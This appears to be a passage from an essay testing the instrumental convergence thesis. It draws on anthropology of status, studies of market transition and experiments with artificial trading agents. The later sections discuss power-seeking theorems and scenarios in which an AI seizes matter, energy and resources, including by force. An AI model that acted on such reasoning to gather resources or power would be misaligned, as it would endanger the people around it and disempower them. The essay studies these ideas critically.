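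## How far does status keep its usefulness from one society to another?

Status can bring the same benefits in societies that award it for different reasons. In Cole and colleagues' model, high rank brought a better marriage whether families gained it through wealth or through birth. So evidence that people in two places admire different things does not show that being admired is more useful in one of them. That would require separate evidence of what status brings in each place.

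### What earns status

The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia grow crops, fish and hunt, and many now also sell produce or work for wages. Von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2008), in *The multiple dimensions of male social status in an Amazonian society*, studied all 57 adult men in a Tsimane village about two hours' drive from a market town. Twenty-nine of the men ranked photographs of their neighbours on measures including fighting ability, influence in community disputes and respect. The researchers calculated how well each trait predicted a man's ranking after allowing for his age and other traits. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a man one standard deviation higher on the trait tends to rank half a standard deviation higher.

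| Trait | Winning fights | Community influence | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical size | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Hunting and other food production | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Schooling, Spanish and wage work | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Allies and close kin | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Men with more schooling and better Spanish tended to have more influence because village meetings often dealt with outsiders, for example over timber sales or government projects. Hunting brought respect but little extra influence. Few men over 50 could read or speak Spanish, since most Tsimane schools were less than 30 years old, and the village's ten oldest men did not rank high. The study covered only 57 men in one village, so the exact coefficients are uncertain, but they suggest that the market and the school had begun to change who had influence at meetings.

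At a more abstract level, people in very different countries agree about what deserves status. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, used ratings from 2,751 people in 14 countries, including China, Eritrea, Germany and Zimbabwe. The raters judged how much each of 240 traits, acts and events, such as being strong or doing charity work, would raise or lower a person's status among peers. Separate groups of Americans, totaling 425 after exclusions, judged what each item implied about someone's ability and willingness to benefit or harm others.

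Ability and willingness to bring benefits each predicted higher status, with coefficients between 0.28 and 0.60. Ability to do harm predicted slightly higher status for men (0.11) but did not reliably predict it for women, and willingness to do harm did not reliably predict it for either. Together the four judgements accounted for 90% of the variation in status ratings. Strength and aggression can raise a person's status, but mostly when others expect to benefit, as they might from a strong ally in a war.

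Durkee and colleagues point out that only Americans judged the benefits and harms, and that people elsewhere might see conformity, for example, as more or less beneficial. Most of the status raters were students, and none of the samples came from a small-scale foraging society. The study also measured opinions about a list of descriptions, so it cannot show who actually rose in status in any group. Its main finding allows for many local differences. If people everywhere admire those who can help them, they will admire good hunters where they eat game and good Spanish speakers where they have to negotiate with loggers.

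### What status brings

*Why Do Men Seek Status?* (von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan, 2011), a later study of Tsimane men, examined how men benefited from high rank. Men who were likely to win fights and men with influence in the community both had more children within marriage than others of their age, and fewer of the influential men's children died. Both groups had more affairs, more support from allies and more deference from rivals, but did not receive extra food from their neighbours. Influence was linked to surviving children most strongly through marriage to women who had first given birth at an earlier age.

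These benefits appeared in a society with little wealth to inherit and no powerful chiefs. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* also reports that high-status men had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and were less likely to have respiratory illness. Good health helps with almost anything, so this finding would matter a great deal if status caused the better health, but illness could also reduce a man's influence.

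*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 results from 46 studies. The studies measured status by physical strength or size, hunting skill, material wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by outcomes such as the number of wives or affairs, births and surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.31. If both follow a bell curve, about 56% of the men in the top half for status are also in the top half for reproductive success, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

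High-status men have a real but small reproductive advantage, well below the estimate of 0.80 for male rank and mating success in other primates. It also varies with marriage rules: for surviving children, the estimate was 0.30 in societies that allow men several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. High-status men in monogamous societies tended instead to have healthier or more productive wives. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* similarly finds, across 90 human populations, that inequality in numbers of children hardly varies with how people get their food, and suggests that norms favouring monogamy help limit this inequality.

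The results barely differed by type of status or by how people made their living. This is good evidence that different kinds of local success can be equally useful, but the method may exaggerate the similarity. The analysis included wealth or hunting skill where the original researchers had linked it to status in that society, so it mostly compares things that already mattered locally. Political influence was the only measure close to status itself. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also found large differences between societies that live in similar ways. For example, Yanomamö warriors in Amazonia had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors did not.

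All these results concern men. In *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*, Estrada (2010) reports von Rueden's explanation that Tsimane women tend to be wary of men outside their families, which makes it hard for a man of 30 to interview them. According to *Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition*, both main research groups that have studied status among the Tsimane have concentrated on men.

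### Foragers who punish boasting

Some groups work hard to stop anyone from rising above the rest. In the 1960s the anthropologist Richard Lee bought a very large ox as a Christmas present for the !Kung foragers he was living with in Botswana. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969), Lee describes how one person after another told him the animal was a bag of bones and would ruin the feast. The ox turned out to be full of fat, and everyone ate well. The !Kung explained afterwards that they always belittle a successful hunter's meat, because a man who kills a lot may start to think of himself as a chief and become dangerous.

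The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that people in egalitarian hunter-gatherer groups want power and status as much as anyone else does, but stay roughly equal because the majority unites against anyone who tries to dominate it. In *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) searched 666 observations from ethnographies of four African hunter-gatherer groups for the methods people use to stay equal. People share food widely, make decisions by consensus and allow their leaders no power to coerce. Someone who feels bullied can move to another camp. In the three groups that mostly eat food soon after they get it, people also formed coalitions against would-be rulers. The fourth group, which relied more on investments that pay off later, used fewer of these methods.

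Thomson and colleagues chose African groups because these groups are among the most egalitarian known. In a first search covering foragers worldwide, they found more accounts of hierarchy than of equality, so the !Kung do not represent all foragers.

Status still matters a good deal even in these groups. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, find inequalities in supposedly egalitarian societies in seven areas, including leadership, social ties and reproduction. They argue that concern for one's own status helps keep the groups relatively equal, since nobody wants to rank below a neighbour. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* describes a similar mix of motives among the Hadza of Tanzania, who share partly because others demand it. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, Congo basin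 foragers who store little wealth, men who received more gifts in an experimental game were more likely to have several wives.

The !Kung norm therefore limits what a good hunter can do with his reputation without making it useless. He may attract allies and a wife if he is modest, but he can't give orders or keep the best meat for himself. If he announced his success, as a job applicant would in many other places, he would lose some of the regard it had earned him.

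### Strength, friends and cattle

Material wealth and personal ties also differ in importance between ways of life. Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, compared 21 populations. They divided wealth into three kinds: embodied wealth E, such as strength and skill; material wealth M, such as land and livestock; and relational wealth R, meaning ties to people who share food or help in other ways. A household's well-being W is then

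W = g × Eᵉ × Mᵐ × Rʳ,

where g is a constant and the exponents e, m and r add up to 1. Each exponent shows roughly how many per cent well-being rises when that kind of wealth rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Among foragers m is 0.15, so a household with twice the material wealth is better off by a factor of 2 to the power 0.15, or about 11%.

The table shows all the exponents converted in this way. Its last column gives von Rueden and Jaeggi's correlations between men's status and reproductive success, which come from a different set of societies. Horticulture means growing crops in garden plots with simple tools.

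| Way of life | Doubling embodied wealth | Doubling relational wealth | Doubling material wealth | Status and reproductive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | +38% | +31% | +11% | 0.18 |
| Horticulture | +44% | +20% | +16% | 0.17 |
| Herding | +20% | +10% | +53% | 0.29 |
| Farming | +21% | +10% | +51% | 0.18 |

For a forager, doubling the number of helpful friends is worth almost three times as much as doubling possessions. For a herder, extra cattle are worth far more than extra friends. These comparisons rest on exponents that anthropologists who knew each population chose by judgement, because comparable data on well-being did not exist. As a check, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues estimated the exponent for material wealth statistically in ten other populations. They got 0.84 for herders, 0.57 for farmers and 0.23 for horticulturalists, which is the same pattern with a wider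 gap.

Relational wealth differs from status, since a person can have loyal friends without ranking high. But Tsimane men with more allies had much more influence, so the two are probably correlated to some extent. If they are, status is less useful, compared with property, to herders and farmers.

Institutions explain only part of this. A family that moves camp several times a year can't use much furniture, whatever its property law. But a herder can live off cattle, or leave them to a son, only if other people recognise the herder's right to them. Children in herding and farming societies were much more likely to end up with material wealth like their parents'. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues suggest that ownership rights in land and livestock may do more to sustain inequality than domesticated plants and animals alone.

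The last column seems to contradict the others, because status appears about equally useful everywhere except perhaps among herders, for whom there were only 15 results. But the two studies measure different things. A correlation compares men with their neighbours and does not measure how far apart they are. If the richest herder has a hundred more cows than the poorest, and the richest forager has two more blankets than the poorest, the correlations with family size could still be identical. Wealthy parents may also choose to have fewer children where each child needs a large inheritance, which von Rueden and Jaeggi mention as a possible reason they found no stronger effect outside foraging.

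### Officials after central planning

The spread of markets in communist countries changed the value of political rank within a few years. In *A Theory of Market Transition* (1989), the sociologist Victor Nee argued that central planning favours officials because they decide who gets what. Once farmers and craftsmen can sell directly to buyers, they keep more of what they produce and can get ahead without an official's help. Nee predicted that political position would then matter less relative to skill and enterprise. In villages near Xiamen, on China's south-east coast, he found that officials' households had no clear advantage in income growth during the early 1980s, while private entrepreneurs did well.

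Later studies found more durable advantages. Yanjie Bian and John Logan (1996) used surveys from the Chinese city of Tianjin in 1988 and 1993 and found that Communist Party members still earned more than comparable workers. Andrew Walder (2002) used a national survey of rural China to show that officials' households still had a substantial income advantage in 1996. Ákos Róna-Tas (1994) found that former officials in Hungary were over-represented among the owners of larger private businesses, which suggests that they had converted political connections into property.

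Nee replied that the theory predicts only a relative decline. Officials can get richer as markets spread, as long as producers gain more. This makes the theory compatible with some of the later findings but harder to test, because the result depends heavily on whom one compares with the officials.

In *Making Capitalism Without Capitalists* (1998), Gil Eyal, Iván Szelényi and Eleanor Townsley studied countries where communist parties had lost power, mainly the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. They distinguish political capital, such as party rank and connections, from cultural capital, such as education and expertise, and from property. Party rank by itself lost much of its value after 1989. Officials did better if they also had a good education and experience running firms. Managers and experts gained more power than any new class of large private owners.

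China's Communist Party stayed in power and kept its influence over land, licences and credit, so officials still had something to offer businessmen. In Central Europe, officials lost that influence when the communist parties lost power, although Róna-Tas's Hungarian evidence shows that some kept their connections afterwards. This difference fits the view that political rank loses more value when the institution behind it collapses than when markets are introduced, but the countries also differed in many other ways.

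### What children and income leave out

All the work on market transition concerns formal office more than how people regard one another. Income is also a poor measure of privilege under central planning, where officials often received better flats, cars or access to special shops instead of higher pay. If a reform replaces an official's free flat with a bigger salary, the measured income gain from holding office rises even though the official is no better off.

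Counting surviving children makes sense for a biologist who wants to know why men evolved to seek status, but it measures success at only one goal. A Tsimane man who wanted no children and cared only about making fine bows would gain nothing from the advantages that von Rueden and colleagues measured in births, but he could still use the allies that status brings. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that in various small-scale societies, allies help a man through conflicts, illness and food shortages, all of which would interfere with making bows as much as with raising a family. Evidence on allies and deference is therefore a better guide to general usefulness than evidence on births, but far fewer studies have measured them. The evidence is also harder to interpret, because allies are both a cause and a result of a man's influence.

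The evidence supports the claim that high rank in one's own society usually helps, at least for men, in foraging, gardening, herding and farming societies. How much it helps, and with what, depends on marriage rules, property and how far others will let anyone rise. There is much less reason to think that a particular person would keep their status if they moved to another society or if the people around them changed their beliefs. Money is similar, in that local currency is useful in most countries, but a traveller may not be able to spend one country's banknotes in another.

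For much of Tsimane history, older men and shamans had the most influence, because people thought they could communicate with forest spirits and ancestors. Shamans have now almost disappeared, partly because of Catholic and evangelical missionaries. By the time von Rueden and colleagues photographed the 57 men, learning Spanish was a better way for a villager to gain influence than becoming a shaman.

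## Does this weaken the claim that different goals lead to the same means?

Persians refused the Mongols' banknotes, extra roubles did not improve a Soviet family's chance of getting a refrigerator, and Tsimane shamans lost their influence. Yet money is still a standard example of a means to almost any goal. Whether such cases weaken the instrumental convergence thesis depends on the argument a critic makes from them.

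### The critic's argument

The simplest version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A means is convergent only if it helps with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Money and status help only where other people respond to them in the right way, and in some situations people do not.
3. So money and status are not convergent without qualification.

The first premise comes from Bostrom's definition. If a defender dropped the part about situations, as some later statements of the thesis do, the thesis would mean only that agents with many different goals have a use for money somewhere. Bostrom wants to predict what an agent will do when observers know little about its goals, and they can't predict whether it will seek money unless they know where it is.

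The evidence for the second premise is better for money than for status, because often only a particular kind of status stops being useful when its holder moves or the neighbours stop valuing it. Both money and status are useless to an agent with nobody else around.

The conclusion is true if "without qualification" means "everywhere". But a means can be useful in a wide range of situations without being useful in all of them, and Bostrom's own candidates fail in some. He points out that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for intelligence of its own. An agent may also gain by changing its final goals, for example if it comes to value keeping its promises as an end in itself and partners who can verify this become willing to deal with it. If a single failure were enough to disqualify a means, nothing would be convergent. The critic has to show that money and status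 fail in so many situations that the rest do not form a wide range.

That is hard to show, because there is no agreed way to count situations. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow (2024) assigns probabilities to an agent's possible desires but sees no natural way to do the same for the decisions it might face. The result depends heavily on how situations are counted. In the first of the three towns, a purse of coins brought an average gain of 1/4. If 90% of situations are like that town and the coins are useless in the rest, the average gain is 0.225. If only 1% are, it is 0.0025. Counting the situations of people alive today gives a figure near the top of this range, while counting every place in the universe where an agent could exist gives one near the bottom, because coins can be spent in hardly any of those places.

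The argument therefore refutes the claim that money and status are useful wherever an agent might be, but it doesn't settle whether they satisfy Bostrom's definition. It does more to weaken money as evidence for the general thesis. Money helps with nearly everything largely because people have organised production and trade to make it so. People may infer from their experience with money that resources in general would be as useful to any agent, but that experience is weak evidence about resources that nobody has made versatile in this way.

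### Limiting the claim to market societies

A defender can accept all this and claim only that money is a convergent means in market societies and that status is one among people who share the relevant norms. This narrower claim is well supported and covers most of the agents that anyone is likely to meet soon. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a paper on the language model OLMo-3, similarly treats the general thesis of instrumental convergence as conditional. It argues that recent criticism changes what the thesis's defenders have to show but does not remove the concern about safety.

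This weakens the claim because it no longer applies to unfamiliar surroundings, where a prediction based on so little knowledge of the agent would be most valuable. Money helps with more goals than the tax return in Bostrom's example does, but an observer has to know the local institutions before predicting that an agent will want either.

The best-known theorems about power also hold the environment fixed. Turner and colleagues describe it as a map showing where each action leads from each state, and vary only the rewards the agent attaches to the states. Suppose one road leads to a region with three final states and another leads to a region with one. Whenever a set of rewards makes the smaller region better, swapping two of the rewards makes the larger region better. So at least half of the rearrangements favour the larger region or are neutral. Taking the purse in the first town is like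 choosing the road to the larger region. If the sellers there stop accepting coins, the map loses the routes that depended on the purse, and the theorem no longer gives any reason to take it.

The proofs also assume that the number of states is finite and that agents always choose optimally. Some require symmetries in the map that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy, although a result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward applies more widely. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

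Thorstad objects to counting options in this way. In the theorems, most rewards favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad imagines replacing it with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. So either designers can make a dangerous agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland, or the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent would want.

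This objection also applies to counting the things money can buy. By the formula used earlier, coins that buy any one of a hundred brands of soap help with 99% of goals, but few real agents care much which soap they get. A market makes money generally useful only if it offers things that serve different goals.

### Money and status as command over cooperation

Raffia cloth, a friend in the stockroom and a £50 tip are all ways of getting other people to do something. Perhaps the means that different goals share is the ability to get other people to cooperate, and money and status are just the forms it takes in particular places. This would explain why some kind of high standing seems to help in every type of society that anthropologists have compared, even though its sources vary.

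Tarsney gives an example of such command without money or rank. A group of friends is ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer. Each friend can therefore bring about any outcome, which is absolute power in Tarsney's sense, and they can all have it at once. Their power consists entirely of the others' readiness to give way, and it would disappear if two of them began to insist on different toppings.

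A description broad enough to cover every case may be true by definition. Gallow notes that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, power is bound to be useful. But cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody concludes that advanced machines will collect them. The description "whatever gets other people to help you" comes close to being true by definition too, and an observer couldn't use it to predict whether an agent will save cloth, learn Spanish or look for a job.

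The claim becomes informative if its defender measures command over cooperation separately from success, such as by counting the people who would do an hour's work on request. The claim can then be false, because a large following has drawbacks as well as benefits. Gallow mentions that having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition that damage one's relationships. If a !Kung hunter tried to turn his reputation into authority, his neighbours would unite against him.

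An agent may also be too strong to need cooperation. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall had suggested that trade and cooperation are so useful that powerful machines would behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) reply in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that the agent in their model trades only while trade brings it more than force would. They accept that cooperation might be a machine's easiest way to get resources from people if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. So even the usefulness of cooperation, a broader means than money or status, depends on the agent's environment, specifically on the balance of power between the agent and everyone else.

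### Do physical resources escape the problem?

A supporter of the thesis can give up money as an example and rely on matter, energy and computation instead. This is closest to Bostrom's own position. He acknowledges that people seek much of their wealth for social reasons, but he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer from this that a superintelligence without social rivals would want only modest resources, perhaps enough to run its own mind.

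His first reason is that such an agent would have other uses for resources. It could run its mind faster and for longer, build backups and defences, or create new lives and civilisations, physical or simulated. His second reason is that acquiring more resources would become easy. Once the agent could build a probe that copies itself, it could settle much of the uninhabited universe after launching only the first one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to calculate how best to run and protect it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made them correctly, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

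None of these uses requires a seller or an admirer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point in a small model, where the universe is divided into regions and each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose each region has ten bits, and there is one region the agent doesn't care about. If the other regions contain at least ten 0s between them, every best plan destroys at least nine of the ten bits in that region. The agent does this because it can use the energy elsewhere, not because it is hostile to the region.

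Benson-Tilsen and Soares's general theorem follows the same reasoning. If an agent is indifferent to a region, can extract more resources from it than the extraction uses up, and can do better elsewhere with the surplus than it ever could without it, then every best plan takes resources from that region. They explicitly allow for non-physical resources, such as technology, so coins could count as a resource in their model wherever someone accepts them.

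The theorem's main limitation is how it treats other agents. In its model, extra resources can never hurt the agent, because they add to what it can do and holding them has no downside. The agent can act separately in each region, and the regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model can include other agents only if the agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions in the regions where those others live.

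*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this condition explicit. If an agent can still do everything it could before, with the same results and at no extra cost, then adding options can't lower the best result it can expect. But acquiring resources in practice takes time, can change the environment and may provoke other people to respond. Suppose a stock of fuel raises an agent's chance of success from 50% to 75%, but if rivals attack to get the fuel, the chance falls to 30%. If they attack with probability q, the agent's chance of success with the fuel is

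0.75(1 − q) + 0.30q = 0.75 − 0.45q.

The fuel is worth having only if q is below about 56%. A court or an army that reduces the risk of attack makes the fuel more useful without changing how it burns.

Bostrom makes similar qualifications. Agents that can't easily gather resources, or turn them into something useful, may do better not to try to get more. An agent that starts late may find that rivals have already taken everything within reach. He adds that if an agent is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, this complicates its reasons in ways that nobody fully understands.

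The usefulness of physical resources therefore also depends on the environment, but differently from that of money. Fuel is useful to anyone with an engine unless somebody takes it or stops them from using it. A strong agent can guard its own fuel, and an agent with no rivals doesn't need to, but neither can make a coin useful by guarding it. This is a good reason to base the thesis on physical resources, as long as its defenders do not apply it to agents that must get those resources from other people. Most people buy their fuel, so for them the usefulness of energy still depends partly on the institutions that make money useful.

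### Building the missing institutions

All these comparisons treat institutions as fixed, but a capable agent might create the ones it needs. The islander Alex turned cigarettes into money, and an agent that ran enough businesses could do the same with its own currency by always accepting it as payment. If it could create market institutions wherever it went, money would be useful to it in many more situations than a survey of existing societies suggests.

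The Mongol rulers of Persia failed to get their paper money accepted despite their power, and a new issuer also has to convince people that it won't print too many notes. An agent needs a great deal before it can issue money, including goods to sell, a reputation for keeping its word or the means to enforce contracts. In that case, these are the means that serve its goals across many situations, and it can produce money once it has them.

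The effort is also worthwhile only for agents of intermediate strength. A weak agent can't change what other people accept. An agent strong enough to take whatever it wants has little reason to set up a currency, just as Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that it has little reason to trade. An agent between these extremes might build markets in order to use what other people know and can do. The size of this middle range depends on how strong agents become relative to the people around them, which none of the theorems covers.

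The reply therefore extends the usefulness of money to some situations that lack markets today, but only for agents that already have considerable resources.

### From usefulness to pursuit

Even if money is useful to an agent in its actual surroundings, the agent may prefer something else, such as rank or free time, so predicting what it will pursue requires some way of comparing them. Tarsney proves that if all we know about the agent's goals is that they meet his three conditions, no ranking of positions can both compare every pair and be convergent.

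The proof uses a choice between two positions, each with four possible outcomes. An agent in the first position can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. An agent in the second can give any one outcome a 1/2 chance, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The first position is a little like having enough money to insure against a single disaster, and the second is a little like having a patron who can improve the odds of one ambition.

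| The agent's goals | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the first position, and one that is hard to please chooses the second. Without knowing which kind is more common, we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose. If each utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the three towns, the two positions are equally attractive, each with an average utility of 0.6. But this result relies on an extra assumption about how agents come to have their goals.

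Few real choices are like the free purse, which left the agent everything it had before. Tarsney concedes that nearly every action closes off some possibilities while opening others. He thinks the thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete control, since that is nearly as attractive as complete control whatever the agent wants. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to complete control and seeking power is risky, the thesis may predict relatively little.

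Gallow also tests the thesis with an agent that can care about how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. For example, the agent might mind having taken the purse even if it ends up with A either way. "A with the purse" and "A without it" are then separate outcomes, with utilities drawn separately. The agent takes the purse if the best outcome available with it is better than the single outcome available without it.

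| Who accepts the coins | Chance of taking the purse if the agent is indifferent to the coins | Chance if it may care how outcomes come about |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of B and C | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Seller of B only | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Nobody | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A weaker bias towards the purse remains in the first two towns. This fits Gallow's finding that agents with random desires tend to favour choices that allow more choices later. He also finds that they tend to leave less to chance and, in many decisions, to preserve their desires. But he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. The bottom row shows that gaining resources doesn't always bring more choices, because the agent there would own more coins but have no more worthwhile choices to make.

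Gallow could use a billion dollars but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, since he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people rob banks, and even fewer try to rule the world. Thorstad therefore separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that some means would help a wide range of goals, that many agents are likely to pursue those means, and that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

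This is a sound objection to inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. It is less reassuring about agents whose goals nobody knows, because Thorstad's example relies on his own values. Tarsney's framework can represent those values by treating the outcomes that follow a robbery as different from the outcomes of staying honest. Robbing the bank then gives Thorstad more to spend but removes from his menu every outcome in which he has not robbed anyone, so the theorem about larger menus doesn't apply.

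The institutions that make money useful also affect which ways of getting it are worthwhile. For example, an agent with no objection to robbery would still have to consider the police and the chance of earning a salary instead.

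## Do artificial agents learn to use money and reputation?

Theorems about power concern imaginary agents with randomly drawn goals, but researchers have also built artificial agents, put them in small economies and recorded what they did. An artificial agent might collect money for at least three reasons. Its designers may have told it to earn money. If it is a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, it may be imitating human writing about money. Or it may have found that money helps it get something else. An experiment supports the instrumental convergence thesis only if it gives some reason to think that the agents found money useful and were not just obeying or imitating.

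In *Money as a Medium of Exchange* (1990), the economists Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent experimented with agents that had never read anything and had no concept of money, so instruction or imitation could explain almost none of the agents' behavior.

### Rules that compete

The agents traded in the three-good economy that experimenters later used with students, where no two types each want what the other makes. There were 50 agents of each type. In every period, each agent met a random partner and decided whether to offer a swap, then whether to eat or keep the good it ended up with. At the start, agents did not know which good they would enjoy or what each would cost to store.

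Each type had a list of if-then rules, such as "if I hold good 2 and my partner holds good 1, offer to trade". The list contained 72 trading rules and 12 eating rules, many of which contradicted each other. Each rule had a strength, a number that started at zero. When several rules fit a situation, the program followed the strongest.

Only eating brings a reward, so a trade that leads to a meal would earn no credit by itself. The program therefore passes part of each rule's strength back to the rule used just before it. An eating rule that specifies one particular good passes back half its strength, and a trading rule that specifies both goods passes back 5%.

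Suppose a type 1 agent swaps good 2 for good 1 and eats it. Eating brings 100 units of utility, and storing the good 2 that the agent then makes costs 1, which leaves 99. A rule's strength is the running average of what it receives minus what it passes back, so the strength S of the eating rule settles near the point where

S = 99 − 0.5S,

which gives S = 66. The trading rule before it receives half of that, 33, and passes back 5% of its own strength, so it settles at about 31. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an online lecture that rebuilds the experiment, reports strengths of 66.2 and 30.0 after 1,000 periods. The second figure is a little low, probably because the program also takes a small tax from trading rules.

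Credit can also reach earlier decisions. A type 2 agent wants good 2 but makes good 3, which the makers of good 2 do not want to eat. The agent can instead trade good 3 for good 1, keep good 1, and later trade it for good 2. When the agent finally eats, credit passes to the second trade, then to the decision to keep good 1, and then to the first trade. After enough repetitions, the rule for accepting good 1 becomes strong even though type 2 agents get nothing from eating it.

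In theory, type 2 agents should hold good 1 half the time. They held it 51% of the time in the original run and 53% in the replication, so good 1 was circulating as money. *Economy of Minds* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, giving each agent a condition for acting and using an economic mechanism to assign credit. In both designs, the internal payments are a bookkeeping method set up by the designers, and agents don't have to decide whether to accept them.

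### A worthless token

Marimon and colleagues then added a token that had no storage cost and gave no agent any utility. They gave one token each to 48 of the 150 agents and raised the storage costs of the three goods to 9, 14 and 29. This time the agents started with random rules, and the program combined successful rules into new ones and deleted weak ones. The table shows the share of each type holding a token after 1,250 periods.

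| | Theory | 1990 run | QuantEcon's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 26% | 46% | 22% |
| Type 2 | 32% | 28% | 37% |
| Type 3 | 38% | 21% | 37% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the program did not let agents eat or discard tokens, so about 32% of agents had to be holding one regardless of how they valued it. The trades are stronger evidence. Around period 1,250 of the original run, 6.6% of type 1 agents gave up good 2 for a token in an average period, and 6.0% spent a token on good 1. All three types spent their tokens only on the good they wanted to eat.

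Nobody had told the agents to collect tokens, and they had no human behaviour to copy, so they must have accepted tokens because doing so raised their utility. But part of that gain came from lower storage costs. A type 1 agent that swapped good 2 for a token saved 14 units of utility per period, even if it could never trade the token away. Duffy and Ochs's students had a similar reason to accept tokens. When Marimon and colleagues tried the token with the original storage costs, under which good 1 cost only 0.1 to store, the economy did not stabilise. They suggest that good 1 was then too close a substitute for the token.

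The 50 agents of each type also shared one list of rules, so a change in one rule changed the behaviour of a third of all traders at once. This may have made it easier to reach a common money, which can fail in the search model because no single seller can make the others accept it. Marimon and colleagues note that sharing rules could also have slowed learning, because all agents of a type had to experiment together. QuantEcon adds that results vary from run to run, and that agents who start with random rules sometimes end up hardly trading.

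### Eating the money

The agents did worse when the benefit of a trade came only later. In another version, Marimon and colleagues raised the utility of eating to 500 and kept the original storage costs. Theory predicts that patient type 1 agents will then accept good 3, despite its storage cost of 20, because they can soon trade it for good 1. They should hold it about 29% of the time, but they never did in either the original run or the replication.

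In the original run, type 1 agents took good 3 but ate it, which gave them no utility. Their eating rules were too general to distinguish good 3 from other goods. In the replication, they refused good 3, and they would have eaten it if they had got any. In both runs, they therefore could not learn what they could have traded it for.

Marimon and colleagues blame their learning method, under which agents experimented too little and were short-sighted at first. Their footnotes support this with results from Marimon and Miller (1989), which used a method that selected whole strategies instead of single rules. In that study, 25 of 30 runs reached the pattern that theory predicts. So a resource can be useful in an environment even if some learners there don't discover it. Ochs and Duffy's students also tended to refuse expensive goods that would have been worth accepting.

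### Fruit traders without a currency

Later researchers replaced the rules with neural networks. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues trained 16 agents, ten of which played at a time in a simulated landscape where they could gather, trade and eat fruit. Each agent had its own network, which started with random settings and learned only from that agent's experience, over an average of 800 million training steps. Agents earned rewards mainly by eating their preferred fruit.

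Artificial agents in a study by Johanson and colleagues learned to trade apples for bananas, and prices mostly moved as supply and demand would predict. Some agents became merchants, carrying fruit from places where it traded for less to places where it traded for more. This depended on the program automatically swapping the fruit when two agents made matching offers. When agents could only give an item away or drop it on the ground, they did not learn to trade, because an agent gains little by giving away an apple before others have learned to give something back. Johanson and colleagues compare the automatic swap to the property rights and conventions that make exchange safe for people.

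This comparison changes an institution while leaving the agents' rewards alone, and no agent had read about trade, so it is good evidence that the institution made trading worthwhile, or at least learnable. It provides no evidence about money, because the game had no currency and the agents did not adopt one. They may not have needed money, since an agent with apples could look for another with bananas. They also had no shared rules to help them coordinate. Johanson and colleagues point out that a convention such as a standard price is easier to discover when agents share one network.

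McKee and colleagues (2021) studied reputation using a game in which food grows only if some players spend time cleaning the water supply. Human players cooperated only when they could easily track who had done their share. Ordinary self-interested learning agents failed to cooperate whether or not others could identify them. The agents behaved more like the people only after the researchers built in a form of *competitive altruism*, a tendency to compete for a reputation for generosity. In this experiment, then, the agents did not learn to care about reputation on their own.

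### Shops and markets run by language models

Language models are trained on text about money before any experiment begins. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), which surveys simulations that use such models as agents, observes that the agents reason with abilities they already have and do not acquire lasting new strategies during the simulation. If a model accepts dollars in its first trade, it can hardly have learned from the simulation that dollars are useful.

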